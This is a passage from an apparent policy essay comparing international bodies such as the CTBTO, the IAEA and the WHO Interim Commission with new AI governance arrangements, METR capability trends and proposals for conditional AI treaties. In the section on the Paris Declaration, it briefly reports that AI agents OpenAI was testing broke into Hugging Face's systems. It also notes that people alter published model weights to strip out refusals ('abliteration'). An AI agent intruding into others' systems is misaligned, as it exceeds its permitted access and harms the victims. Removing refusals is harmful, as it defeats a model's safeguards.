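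Any one of the 44 can therefore block the treaty indefinitely, and nine are doing so. AP's *Head of organization overseeing nuclear test ban treaty issues warning to US* (2026) lists five that have signed but not ratified (China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States), three that have not signed (India, North Korea and Pakistan), and Russia, which withdrew its ratification in 2023, citing the American failure to ratify.

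Support elsewhere is nearly universal. Tonga's ratification in July 2026 was the 179th, and 188 states have signed, according to CTBTO's *Tonga ratifies CTBT, completing Treaty universalisation* (2026). Under the chemical treaty's rule, which required any 65 ratifications, the test ban would have been in force for more than 20 years. Its inspectors could have worked in every country that joined, though the treaty would not have bound those that stayed out.

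The signatories set up a preparatory commission on 19 November 1996 by their own resolution, without waiting for the treaty to enter into force (CTBTO, *Resolution Establishing the Preparatory Commission for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization*, 1996). The commission is usually known as the CTBTO, after the future organisation. *First Preparatory Commission Meeting of the CTBTO* (Johnson, 1996) reports that delegates suspended the meeting on 22 November because they could not agree on a budget, a structure or whom to appoint. They met again in March 1997, and the secretariat opened in Vienna on 17 March (CTBTO, *The Preparatory Commission*), less than six months after the first states signed the treaty.

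The treaty itself made an early start possible, because it requires the verification system to be operational on the day it enters into force. Governments could build the network under that clause without waiting for the treaty to bind them. The staff also inherited a tested design for the seismic part from the Group of Scientific Experts. They have since built most of a network that will have 321 monitoring stations and 16 laboratories in 89 countries:

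| Stations at the end of 2025 | Planned | Certified | What they detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seismic, primary and auxiliary | 170 | 155 | Shock waves in the ground |
| Infrasound | 60 | 54 | Very low sound in the air |
| Hydroacoustic | 11 | 11 | Sound in the oceans |
| Radionuclide | 80 | 73 | Radioactive particles and, at some stations, gases |

According to CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), signatories shared a budget of about $139 million in 2025, the secretariat had 325 staff, and the network carried an average of 36 gigabytes of data and analysis a day. The seismologists' trial of 1991 carried about 3 megabytes a day. The secretariat has roughly a hundred times as many staff as the biological convention's support unit had when it was founded, although the biological convention is in force and the test ban is not.

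Countries that refuse to ratify the test-ban treaty still take part in its monitoring. The CTBTO certified a new Chinese station in 2025, and the United States runs many others. Russia hosts 32 of the 337 facilities and completed the last of its 32 in December 2023, soon after withdrawing its ratification. According to a Russian newspaper's interview with Robert Floyd, the head of the CTBTO, Russia still operates them and sends the data to Vienna (Chernenko, *«Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям»*).

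But all this depends on continued consent. Of the 89 host countries, 50 have signed an agreement or arrangement that settles matters such as taxes and customs for monitoring equipment. Elsewhere, spare parts can get stuck at the border. Some poorer countries can't afford to maintain the auxiliary stations that the treaty makes their responsibility, so the European Union and a few governments help. By the end of 2025 the CTBTO had collected about 84 percent of that year's contributions, down from about 94 percent a year earlier. The network was built for a treaty that was expected to take effect within a few years, but it has become a permanent expense, and much of its equipment is reaching the end of its useful life.

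### What the network can and cannot detect

The network detected all six nuclear tests that North Korea announced between 2006 and 2017. According to CTBTO (2026), it can reliably detect explosions equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, roughly 3 percent of the force of the Hiroshima bomb. States also use the network's data for tsunami warnings, and scientists use it to study subjects such as whale migration, so governments have reasons to maintain the stations even when nobody is testing bombs.

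A dispute in February 2026 showed the network's limits. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* reports that the United States accused China of carrying out a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020, and that China responded by urging Washington to renew its commitment to the moratorium on testing. Floyd said on 6 February that the network had detected nothing with the characteristics of a nuclear test on the day of the alleged test. After further questions, he added in a second statement, CTBTO (2026), that stations had recorded two very small seismic events in the area, 12 seconds apart. Both were far below the 500-tonne level, and the data were not enough to determine their cause.

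Once the treaty is in force, a member could ask for an inspection in such a case. Thirty of the organisation's 51 council members would have to approve it, whereas an OPCW challenge inspection goes ahead unless about the same number vote to stop it. Inspectors could then search up to 1,000 square kilometres for small aftershocks, disturbed ground and radioactive gases. The preparatory commission can do none of this, because no state is yet obliged to admit its inspectors.

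Delay would also destroy much of the evidence. Argon-37, a radioactive gas that an underground nuclear explosion produces in the surrounding rock, loses half its activity every 35 days, and less than a thousandth is left after a year. So even if all nine states ratified tomorrow, inspectors would probably arrive too late to determine what happened in June 2020.

In the meantime the commission is practising inspections in the Namibian desert, where about 250 experts are looking for signs of an imaginary nuclear test in an exercise that runs until 20 November 2026. Africanews' *Experts gather in Namibia for nuclear test verification exercise* (2026) reports that this is only the third such exercise, after Kazakhstan in 2008 and Jordan in 2014. One team plays the inspectors and another plays the government under suspicion, while the organisers hide evidence in the landscape. In 2025 the commission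 had 236 people in training or on its roster of stand-in inspectors, but the inspection manual was still a draft after almost 30 years.

These exercises can show whether the equipment works and whether a team can find planted clues. We learn less from them about a real inspection, because Namibia volunteered and has nothing to hide. Officials defending a secret test site would have far more to lose than the players in an exercise, and would argue over every route and every sample.

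The network can't prevent tests either. Countries carried out more than 2,000 tests before 1996 and have carried out fewer than a dozen since. But the main nuclear powers had already stopped or were about to stop when the treaty opened for signature, so the network can't account for the whole decline. In late 2025 both the United States and Russia threatened to resume testing. AP quotes Floyd's warning that others would follow in "a spiral that we do not want to see start". The risk of detection would not deter a government that had announced its test in advance.

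### Which tasks needed a treaty in force

Temporary bodies can even handle emergencies. Governments adopted the constitution of the World Health Organization in July 1946, but it did not take effect until April 1948. In between, an Interim Commission of 18 states took over the work of older health bodies. When cholera broke out in Egypt in September 1947, the commission helped find vaccine, coordinated shipments from many countries and advised governments on quarantine. More than 10,000 people died before the epidemic ended. The commission could do this without a constitution in force because Egypt wanted help and other countries were willing to send it. It had much less influence over governments that restricted travel and trade more harshly than its experts thought necessary.

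The same limit appears in the weapons cases. Before a treaty took effect, international staff could do almost anything that the governments concerned had agreed to, but they could not compel anyone:

| Task | Possible before entry into force? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Write procedures, test laboratories, train inspectors | Yes | Chemical weapons, 1993–97; nuclear tests since 1997 |
| Monitor from a distance | Yes, with the consent of host countries | More than 300 test-ban facilities |
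| Help in an emergency | Yes, on request | Egypt, 1947 |
| Destroy weapons | Yes, if the owner chooses | The United States began destroying chemical weapons in 1990, but binding deadlines came with the treaty |
| Obtain declarations of secret stocks | Not in these cases | India declared its chemical weapons only in 1997 |
| Inspect a state that objects | No | The seismic events of June 2020 |

Bringing a treaty into force is also not enough to allow inspections. The biological convention took effect after only three years, but its members never agreed to inspections, so it gave nobody the right to carry them out. Founders who want compulsory inspections need a treaty that provides for them and is in force.

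The chemical and test-ban commissions and the WHO's Interim Commission all worked from a finished text that governments had already signed or adopted, so they knew what they were preparing for and could ask members for money on that basis. Their experience is little guide to a body that starts with no agreed text, such as the UN testing unit that Accascina proposes for AI. The Group of Scientific Experts is a better precedent for such a body, but it only designed and tested a monitoring system.

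Starting early might also discourage ratification. The United States and China receive the network's data without having ratified the treaty, so they already enjoy one of its main benefits, and the commission's success may have made ratification seem less urgent. This can't explain the most important American refusal, the Senate's rejection of the treaty in October 1999, because the network had hardly begun to operate by then. It could still help explain why no later president has asked the Senate to vote again, although a simpler explanation is that too few senators support the treaty.

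Researchers could look for this effect among countries that ratified late. The CTBTO knows when each one first obtained access to the data. If access weakens the motive to ratify, countries that received data early should have taken longer to ratify than similar countries that did not. Researchers would learn more about small states this way than about the nine whose ratifications the treaty still needs. To study those nine, historians will need records of officials' discussions about whether to ratify and what they expected to gain.

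China, Russia and the United States could each invite a team of the commission's trained inspectors to a former test site, under rules agreed for that visit alone. These visits would show more directly whether rivals will accept inspection on their own soil before a treaty legally requires it. To learn whether inspections can detect cheating, the governments would also have to let the inspectors choose where to look.

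## What the new bodies and agreements on AI have done first

No international body for AI can yet send inspectors into a country that objects. Since 2023 governments have started two scientific reports, a yearly dialogue, joint tests of AI models, and a channel between Washington and Beijing. They have also set up an organisation in Shanghai and signed a declaration with companies. Several of these efforts are only months old, so they show more about what governments were willing to do first than about what works.

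### Two scientific reports

The older assessment is the International AI Safety Report, which grew out of the study that Britain commissioned at Bletchley Park. The Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and more than 100 experts contribute. They published full editions in January 2025 and February 2026, with two short updates in between. Governments nominate advisers, but the scientists control the text. The report is not backed by a treaty, and its writers have no right to see companies' data.

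The second assessment comes from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the UN General Assembly created in August 2025. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity. The founding resolution asks them for an annual summary report that is useful to policymakers but doesn't tell them what to do. The Assembly didn't appoint the members until February 2026, but they had a preliminary report by July and have issued shorter briefs since. By comparison, the IPCC took nearly two years from its first session to its first report.

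The two reports that Pouget and colleagues proposed in 2024, a fast one controlled by scientists and a broader one under the UN, now more or less exist. In February 2026 the United States and Paraguay were the only states to vote against the list of members for the UN panel, while 117 states, including China, voted for it. An American diplomat called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. The United States also did not back the second edition of the International AI Safety Report, the one controlled by scientists, though it had supported the first.

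People who want to start with assessment argue that a study requires less of governments than any other kind of work, yet the United States, which has the most advanced AI companies, would not endorse even that. It may object partly to the UN, but that can't explain its attitude to the Safety Report, which is not a UN product. American scientists still contribute to both reports, but the reports lack official acceptance. If Parson is right about the ozone talks, assessments change behaviour only when rival governments accept them as authoritative.

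### A forum with nothing yet to negotiate

The same UN resolution created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments meet companies, researchers and civil society groups. The first session took place in Geneva in July 2026, and the next is due in New York in May 2027. The UN's advisers had recommended two meetings a year. Participants can discuss the panel's findings and compare national policies, but the dialogue has no power to adopt binding rules.

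The United States objects to this mechanism too. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that his government rejected attempts by international bodies to control AI centrally. Neither the panel nor the dialogue could do that, but American officials seem to worry about what the two might become. That worry has some basis, since many supporters of starting small hope that small bodies will gain powers later.

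AI diplomats have a forum but no draft treaty to discuss in it, whereas the climate diplomats of 1988 had no forum of their own. The Geneva session was a poor test of whether assessment helps negotiators, because the panel published its report the same month and delegations had little time to use it. By May 2027 they will have had the report for ten months, and researchers could then compare what governments say on the questions it covered with what they said in Geneva.

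### Testing models together

Practical work started earlier, in November 2024, when government institutes that test AI formed a network. Its founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The network, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, doesn't include China.

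The institutes began with a trial on one of Meta's published models, and found that small differences in how they ran a test could change the result. In a later exercise they tested models in ten languages, including Japanese and Kiswahili. Safeguards tended to be somewhat weaker in languages other than English. The institutes also used another AI model to grade the answers, but people still had to check its grades. In 2025 they tested agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks such as using software or the web. They looked at whether agents leaked sensitive information, helped with fraud or could be used for hacking.

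This is mitigation in a weak sense, because the network can't require anyone to repair a model or delay its release. Its exercises resemble the seismologists' trials before the test-ban treaty, but those trials included both sides of the Cold War. The AI network has no Chinese member, so its exercises can't show whether the United States and China would trust each other's measurements. A joint test with a Chinese institute would be a start, and it could use a published model so that nobody had to reveal secrets.

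### A founding treaty in Shanghai

China, by contrast, began with a treaty. It proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025. On 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries, including Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Laos, signed the founding agreement in Shanghai, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing. The next day he called WAICO a "natural development" of an initiative that President Xi Jinping had launched in 2023, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

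Eight more countries signed at the end of July: Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam (Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026)). By 12 August, the Chinese foreign minister was referring to 38 founding states.

The agreement came together quickly because it requires members to give up very little. Anna Sytnik (2026), a member of a Russian expert council on the BRICS group of emerging economies, describes its text in a column for the newspaper *Kommersant*. Any state may join. Each member has one vote in a council, which tries to reach consensus and otherwise decides by a two-thirds majority. If all 38 founders voted, a decision would need 26 votes, so 13 members could block it. The only other permanent body is a secretariat, and the headquarters will be in Shanghai. The agreement covers only civilian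 uses of AI. Members are to settle disputes through talks, and nobody can force them into arbitration.

WAICO's main functions are harmonising technical standards, making AI products work together and supporting open-source software, according to *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026). Its publisher, the RCC, is a regional communications body to which six of WAICO's founders belong. The Russian business site Klerk.ru also lists help with national strategies, joint research and education, and the use of AI in industry and medicine. Most of these functions are about sharing the benefits of AI. The standards could lower risks if they included safety tests and members applied them.

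Sytnik notes that WAICO aims to shape technical standards but will have no permanent, independent scientific body. She also finds gaps in the funding rules. With the council's approval, WAICO may accept voluntary funds from governments, companies and individuals, but the agreement doesn't limit any one donor's share or require a public register of gifts. China can be outvoted in the council like any other member, but as host, and presumably a large donor, it could still have considerable influence over what the secretariat prepares and which projects go ahead.

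WAICO is probably best described as an organisation that states have signed up to but are still building. China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November (Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026)). Xinhua reported that three days later a foreign ministry spokesman said China was the first to ratify and would keep working to bring the organisation into operation. Russia's government accepted the agreement later that month and told its foreign ministry to notify China, according to the Russian broadcaster Vesti. Klerk.ru says that the agreement takes effect on 26 November, but it gives the same date for the Russian decree, so it may have confused the two. Sytnik wrote in the autumn that many founders had not finished ratifying.

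Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics* reports that at WAICO's "first summit" in Beijing, Iran asked for a department on AI ethics and for fair access to computing power and models. An Iranian official also urged action against military AI, which the agreement doesn't cover. If the agreement was not yet in force, the summit was a meeting of signatories, who could discuss such proposals but probably couldn't create departments.

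So far, WAICO has done less than China has announced in support of its aims. According to Sytnik, China promised developing countries 5,000 places on training programmes, centres for applying AI, and a weather-warning system for 30 states. These offers could go ahead even if WAICO never opened. The IAEA also started with training, but its statute already contained strong inspection rights that it could use later. Sytnik mentions no such rights in the Shanghai agreement. Members might have to amend WAICO's founding text before it could check dangerous AI work.

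No member of the G7 or the European Union has joined WAICO. Seven of the eleven BRICS members have signed, but India has not, and Singapore is still considering an invitation. The United States leads a rival grouping, Pax Silica, meant to secure supplies of chips and AI technology. Kazakhstan has joined both. Sytnik reports that American officials drafted a warning that countries that join both could lose their place in Pax Silica. In November China's ambassador to Washington nevertheless invited the United States to join WAICO, according to UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico organization*. The drafted warning suggests that the United States is unlikely to accept.

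### A call for an institution with triggers

On 21 September 2026 the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, and the Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, published "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models". By then 22 leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission supported it (Office of the President of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026)). They included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya and the United Arab Emirates. Kazakhstan and South Africa, which had signed the WAICO agreement, also backed the call, so governments evidently don't have to side with one camp on every issue.

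The leaders asked AI companies for safety protocols, mandatory testing before release and independent evaluators with enough access to judge the risks. They asked governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. Most ambitiously, they asked UN member states to consider founding an institution that would write standards, make it possible to check compliance, and convene governments whenever an AI system passed one of several agreed capability thresholds. Hindustan Times notes that the call is not binding, creates no agency and doesn't specify the thresholds. The United States, China, Britain and France had not signed it.

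Under the proposal, crossing a threshold would only trigger a meeting, whereas crossing a computing limit in MIRI's draft treaty makes a training run illegal. A government might accept the thresholds far more readily than the limit. False alarms would also do little harm, so the founders could set the thresholds low and learn from a few unnecessary meetings.

At present, the companies themselves or the national institutes they choose to admit would have to measure the capability and report it. A developer may use a powerful model internally for months before releasing it. If the developer tests it only before release, the governments may meet long after the model crossed the threshold. The institution would need information about models still in training, a requirement the call doesn't spell out.

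Stubb and Støre wouldn't need a new UN institution to try this. The governments behind the call could pick a test that developers already run, agree on a practice threshold, and record how many days pass between a company seeing the result and officials from every country meeting. If governments that want the system to work took two months to meet, they would learn this before writing the rule into a treaty.

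### A channel between Washington and Beijing

Four days after the call, following a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents and what it called a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". Axios reported the agreement, and China's statement uses the name "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The two governments were to hold their next exchange by November.

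It is unclear whether the AI experts met for that exchange. Officials would have had an opportunity in November, when Trump was expected in Shenzhen for a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. The governments have not made public any duty to report a particular kind of incident or to respond within a set time.

Even so, this is the only new arrangement built around the two countries with the leading developers. A channel is also close to the first steps that both Robinson and MIRI recommend. It requires little, since neither side has to open a laboratory or reveal where its chips are. It would be useful in an emergency, for example if an AI agent from one country attacked computers in the other and the victims had to decide quickly whether a government had ordered it.

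The two governments could test the channel fairly easily by sending each other invented incident reports without warning, at inconvenient hours, and timing the replies. They could then publish the number of drills and the average delay without revealing the messages' contents.

### Nine governments and nine companies in Paris

The Paris Declaration of 9 November 2026 goes into more practical detail than the September call. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments as signatories: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. Nine companies also signed: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia.

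Five of the governments had already backed the September call. France and Britain, which had not, joined this time, along with Japan and Sierra Leone. The United States and China did not join. Several American companies did, but Google, Meta and xAI did not, nor did any Chinese developer.

The declaration makes three broad commitments. Its signatories want a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, clear responsibility for everyone involved in AI, and systems for sharing information and giving early warning. The wording is much firmer on some points than on others:

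| Subject | Who is addressed | How firm the wording is |
|---|---|---|
| Common evaluation framework | All signatories | They are committed to establishing one |
| Evaluation results | All signatories | They agree to publish the non-sensitive findings in a standard format |
| Ability to shut models down | Developers | They commit to it, including during training and internal use |
| Evaluation by outsiders | Developers | They commit to support it "where appropriate" |
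| Protection for whistleblowers | Governments | They commit to offer secure channels |
| Liability for large-scale damage | Governments | They recognise that laws need to settle it |
| Sharing reports of serious incidents | All signatories | They recognise the value of doing more |
| New mechanism for incidents | All signatories | They recognise the value of exploring whether one would help, but don't promise to do so |

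The promise on shutting models down is probably the most useful, because it covers systems the public has never seen. But it applies only to operations "within their control". Once a company has published a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), anyone can run a copy, and the company can't switch it off. People can also alter the copy to stop it refusing dangerous requests. The declaration calls this "abliteration" and acknowledges the risk, but doesn't say what developers should do about it.

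The Paris text's section on incidents is weaker than one might expect from its signatories. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing had broken into Hugging Face's systems. Both companies are signatories. According to OpenAI's report, Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI found only on 20 July that its agents had probably carried it out. A shared alert system might have shortened this four-day gap, which the signatories could use as a baseline for judging any system they build.

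The companies' promise to comply with safety standards is also limited, because it covers only standards that "competent national authorities" set or recognise. For Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, the most important authority is the American government, which didn't sign. If it sets no strict standards, the promise adds little to what these companies already do at home.

The declaration sets no deadlines and creates no secretariat or budget. It says that existing networks, including the one that runs the joint tests, can help make evaluations comparable, but it provides no new staff for them. By the middle of 2027, outsiders should be able to check easily whether the promised public repository exists and holds results from several countries in the same format. If it does, a small group of governments and companies will have produced something practical in well under a year without a treaty.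 An empty repository would give people who distrust voluntary action a good example of its failure.

### Guterres sets a deadline

On 23 November, two weeks after Paris, Guterres called on UN member states to develop a broader, multilateral framework for managing AI risks "within the next year", with "independent and credible oversight", Arab News reported. He was speaking at a conference in Bridgetown, Barbados. As Secretary-General, he has no means of enforcing that deadline. He had also welcomed the call by Stubb and Støre in September.

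WAICO's founders showed that a year is enough time to write general principles, but it looks very short for agreeing on oversight of the companies that build frontier models. Governments needed nearly three years after Eisenhower's speech to agree on the IAEA's statute, and the drafting went fastest once both main rivals, the United States and the Soviet Union, took part. The time needed to agree on AI oversight will also depend on whether the United States and China take part. American officials already object to a UN panel that only writes reports, so they would presumably object more to a UN overseer.

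The May 2027 session of the Global Dialogue falls almost exactly halfway through Guterres's year. If governments have a draft framework to discuss by then, his deadline will look ambitious but possible. Member states could also meet the deadline nominally by adopting a short list of principles and leaving oversight for later, roughly as a framework convention does.

### What each arrangement can test

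None of these arrangements has full powers, so none tests the view that a new body should have them from the outset. They do put the other views into practice, although some of the comparisons will be hard to interpret. If the Paris signatories publish good evaluations while WAICO is still collecting ratifications, the difference may have less to do with the order of work than with the Paris group's membership, which includes OpenAI, Anthropic and the British institute. Comparing what each body has done after one year with what it promised would be more informative.

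| Arrangement | First function | Powers | United States | China | View on order that it tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | Assessment | Publishes findings | Backed the 2025 edition, not the 2026 one | Nominated an adviser | Assess first, with scientists in control |
| UN scientific panel | Assessment | Publishes findings | Voted against its membership | Voted for its membership | Assess first, under the UN |
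| Global Dialogue | Forum that could lead to treaty-making | Discusses; adopts no binding rules | Objects | Supports | Talk on the basis of shared findings |
| International Network | Mitigation, through testing methods | None over developers | Member | Not a member | Act first, without a treaty |
| WAICO | Treaty-making | Council votes on its work; no known inspection rights | Outside, but invited | Founder and host; has ratified | Agree first and add substance later |
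| Stubb and Støre's call | Proposal for standards and verification | None | Did not sign | Did not sign | Begin with willing states and set triggers |
| US–China dialogue and incident channel | Mitigation, through emergency contact | None made public | Takes part | Takes part | Begin with the two leading powers |
| Paris Declaration | Mitigation | Political promises | Government absent; some companies signed | Absent | Act first, with willing states and companies |
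| Guterres's Bridgetown call | Proposal for a common framework | None | No commitment yet | No commitment yet | Agree first, by a fixed date |

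## How much time does AI leave for a sequence?

Guterres gave governments a year to develop a framework for AI. Earlier agreements on dangerous technologies usually took longer. The table below shows the time from the first organised assessment or formal proposal to the entry into force of rules. The figures in brackets are differences in calendar years.

| Case | Start | Rules in force | First inspection, or nearest equivalent |
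|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone | Research plan, 1977 | Montreal Protocol, 1989 (12) | Committee to examine compliance, 1990 (13) |
| Climate | IPCC's first session, 1988 | Kyoto Protocol, 2005 (17) | Expert reviews of countries' reports, 1995 (7) |
| IAEA | Atoms for Peace speech, 1953 | Statute, 1957 (4); non-proliferation treaty, 1970 (17) | First reactor, 1962 (9) |
| Chemical weapons | Working group in Geneva, 1980 | Convention, 1997 (17) | First inspections, 1997 (17) |
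| Partial test ban | Conference of Experts, 1958 | Treaty, 1963 (5) | None; states use their own instruments |
| Comprehensive test ban | Group of Scientific Experts, 1976 | Not in force after 50 years | Data centre in Vienna, 2000 (24); no inspection yet |

The starting dates are partly a matter of choice. Diplomats were already discussing chemical weapons in Geneva in the late 1960s, so starting there would add about a decade to the chemical weapons row. The two quickest results, the IAEA's statute and the partial test ban, required the least of the states that joined. Rules that made states cut production or emissions, open their nuclear programmes or destroy weapons took between 12 and 17 years.

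### How quickly AI changes

AI could change a great deal in that time. The best-known measure of its pace comes from METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, which times human experts on self-contained tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. It runs each AI model several times on the same tasks and fits a curve to the successes and failures. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50 percent time horizon as the task length, measured in human working time, at which the curve predicts the model will succeed half the time. A two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of the tasks a model can manage, not how long it works alone. Models usually finish such tasks several times faster than people.

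*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, found that the horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR (2026) repeated the calculation in January with more long tasks and got nearly the same figure for the whole period, 196 days. But the doubling time was 131 days since 2023 (range 107 to 161) and 89 days since 2024. Four months is a reasonable round number for the recent doubling time.

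The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a LessWrong forum post, ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift any one horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and estimated the rest. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) notes that METR's 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, had a range of 5 to 66 hours. METR calls any measurement above 16 hours on that set of tasks unreliable.

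Some doublings are also easier than others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes differ little in how hard they are for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Leading models crossed most of the 2-to-30-minute range between early 2023 and the end of 2024, so part of the recent speed-up may reflect these easier doublings.

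The measure's harshest critics doubt that it is a good guide to real work. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* calls the tasks contrived and the sample of people small and biased. METR itself says its tasks are cleaner than most jobs, and its human completion times are closer to a new hire's than to those of someone who knows the project.

In November 2026 METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It added longer and more open-ended tasks, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of a report in MIT Technology Review. Some abilities were still growing exponentially, but models did worse on tasks that needed judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the tests useful.

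### Faster and slower views

The strongest recent evidence for the view that AI is advancing fast comes from inside Anthropic. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR spent 11 weeks there and estimated that by October 2026 the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed roughly 80 percent of the speed-up to the use of AI in research, but this estimate is very uncertain. Outsiders can't check these findings properly because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful.

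In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam argues for a slower timeline, using data on how companies use AI in their own research. He calculates that the longest such tasks models can complete with 80 percent success would take a person about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates based on METR's benchmark are 33 times higher than the OpenAI figure. Naam also cites economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who think that higher spending and other inputs explain much of Anthropic's acceleration.

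A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so if AI improved at real work as fast as it does on the benchmark, doubling every four months, its performance on real work would lag by only about 20 months. Naam's more important claim is that OpenAI's 80 percent horizon grew far more slowly than the benchmark trend between June and October, so the gap is widening. If he is right, governments have much more time than the METR trend implies.

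OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives figures that don't fully support either side. Between March and October, its agents' estimated success rate rose from 23 to 46 percent on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks of four to eight hours. They did better on the longer tasks in October than on tasks half as long in March, so the length of task they could complete at that low success rate more than doubled in seven months. Agents can therefore complete many more long tasks and still be too unreliable to work unsupervised, and OpenAI says people are still central to its research.

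Some forecasters expect a slowdown but not a long wait. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post written after the January update, predicts that growth will return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, as companies run out of room to shift more computing power into reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). Its median forecast still gives only three years until artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people across most intellectual work.

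### One founding period at four speeds

The IAEA's statute entered into force 43 months after the Atoms for Peace speech. At four months per doubling, 43 months is about eleven doublings, and eleven doublings multiply a task's length by 2,048. A model that started with one-hour tasks would end with tasks that take a person about 2,000 hours, roughly a working year. This is arithmetic, not a forecast. It assumes that the trend continues far beyond anything METR can measure, and the result changes enormously with the doubling time:

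| Doubling time | Basis | Doublings in 43 months | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | METR's trend since 2024 | 14.8 | About 28,000-fold |
| 4 months | Rounded from METR's trend since 2023 | 10.8 | About 1,700-fold |
| 196 days | METR's trend since 2019 | 6.7 | About 100-fold |
| 12 months | An invented slowdown | 3.6 | About 12-fold |

In the last row, the rules governments wrote at the start would probably still describe the technology fairly well when they took effect, so a body could assess first and negotiate afterwards without falling too far behind. In the first two rows, AI might change so much by then that any limit tied to particular models would be useless. The founders have to choose an order before they know which row applies. They can prepare for the faster rows by putting procedures in the treaty and leaving technical limits to a committee that can change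 them within weeks.

### Two treaties in five months

Governments can also negotiate much faster than the first table suggests. On 26 April 1986 a reactor exploded at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine. The Soviet government did not announce the accident until two days later, after Swedish instruments had detected the fallout. On 26 September, five months after the explosion, the IAEA's member states adopted two conventions, one on notifying other countries of nuclear accidents and one on helping countries respond to them. The first entered into force on 27 October and the second the following February.

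The explosion had settled whether an accident could harm people in other countries. The IAEA already had the staff and the meeting rooms, and in 1984 and 1985 it had published voluntary guidelines on emergency help and on reporting accidents, so government experts needed only about four weeks that summer to turn these into draft treaties. The Soviet Union had the most reason to be embarrassed, but it supported the idea, and its leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, had called for an early warning system in May. Each convention needed the consent of only three states and took effect 30 days after the third.

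The conventions also required very little. If an accident might spread dangerous radioactivity to another country, the government has to say promptly what happened, where and when. It can choose whether to report accidents with nuclear weapons. A country asked for help has to answer promptly, but it may refuse. Neither convention set a safety standard for reactors or let anyone inspect one, so neither would have prevented Chernobyl. Governments adopted a convention on the safety of nuclear power plants only in 1994, and it took effect in 1996, more than ten years after the accident. Even then, members mainly had to report on their plants and review one another's reports.

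Treaties can be quick, but the ones agreed within five months in 1986 covered only warning and help, and didn't restrict the dangerous activity itself. Governments could aim for similar AI treaties in the same time, which is little more than one doubling at four months per doubling. To prepare, they could agree now on a voluntary form for reporting AI incidents, which negotiators could make binding after a scare. But it would be reckless to leave stricter rules until then, because the first serious AI accident might be one that nobody can contain.

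### Agreeing on the response in advance

Another way to save time is to agree on a response before anyone needs it. The leaders who signed the September 2026 call wanted capability thresholds that would trigger a meeting of governments. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a "conditional AI safety treaty" with a much stronger response.

The first proposed trigger is the amount of computing power used to train a model. National AI safety institutes would set and revise the threshold and decide how to count the calculations. If a model exceeded the threshold, the institutes or other public bodies would test it at intervals during development, with access to its inner workings. Accredited private auditors could check the developer's security and handling of risks.

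The second trigger is a judgement by the institutes that a model poses an unacceptable risk. Member states must then make sure that the model's development pauses. An international body might carry out inspections, but each government would enforce the pause on its own territory. Scholefield and colleagues say that the treaty could work only if the United States and China joined.

A conditional treaty should be easier to sign than an unconditional ban. A government that doubts the danger can expect never to face a pause, so the promise seems to require little of it. The promise becomes hard to keep when a government has to stop its own leading company just as that company builds something very powerful.

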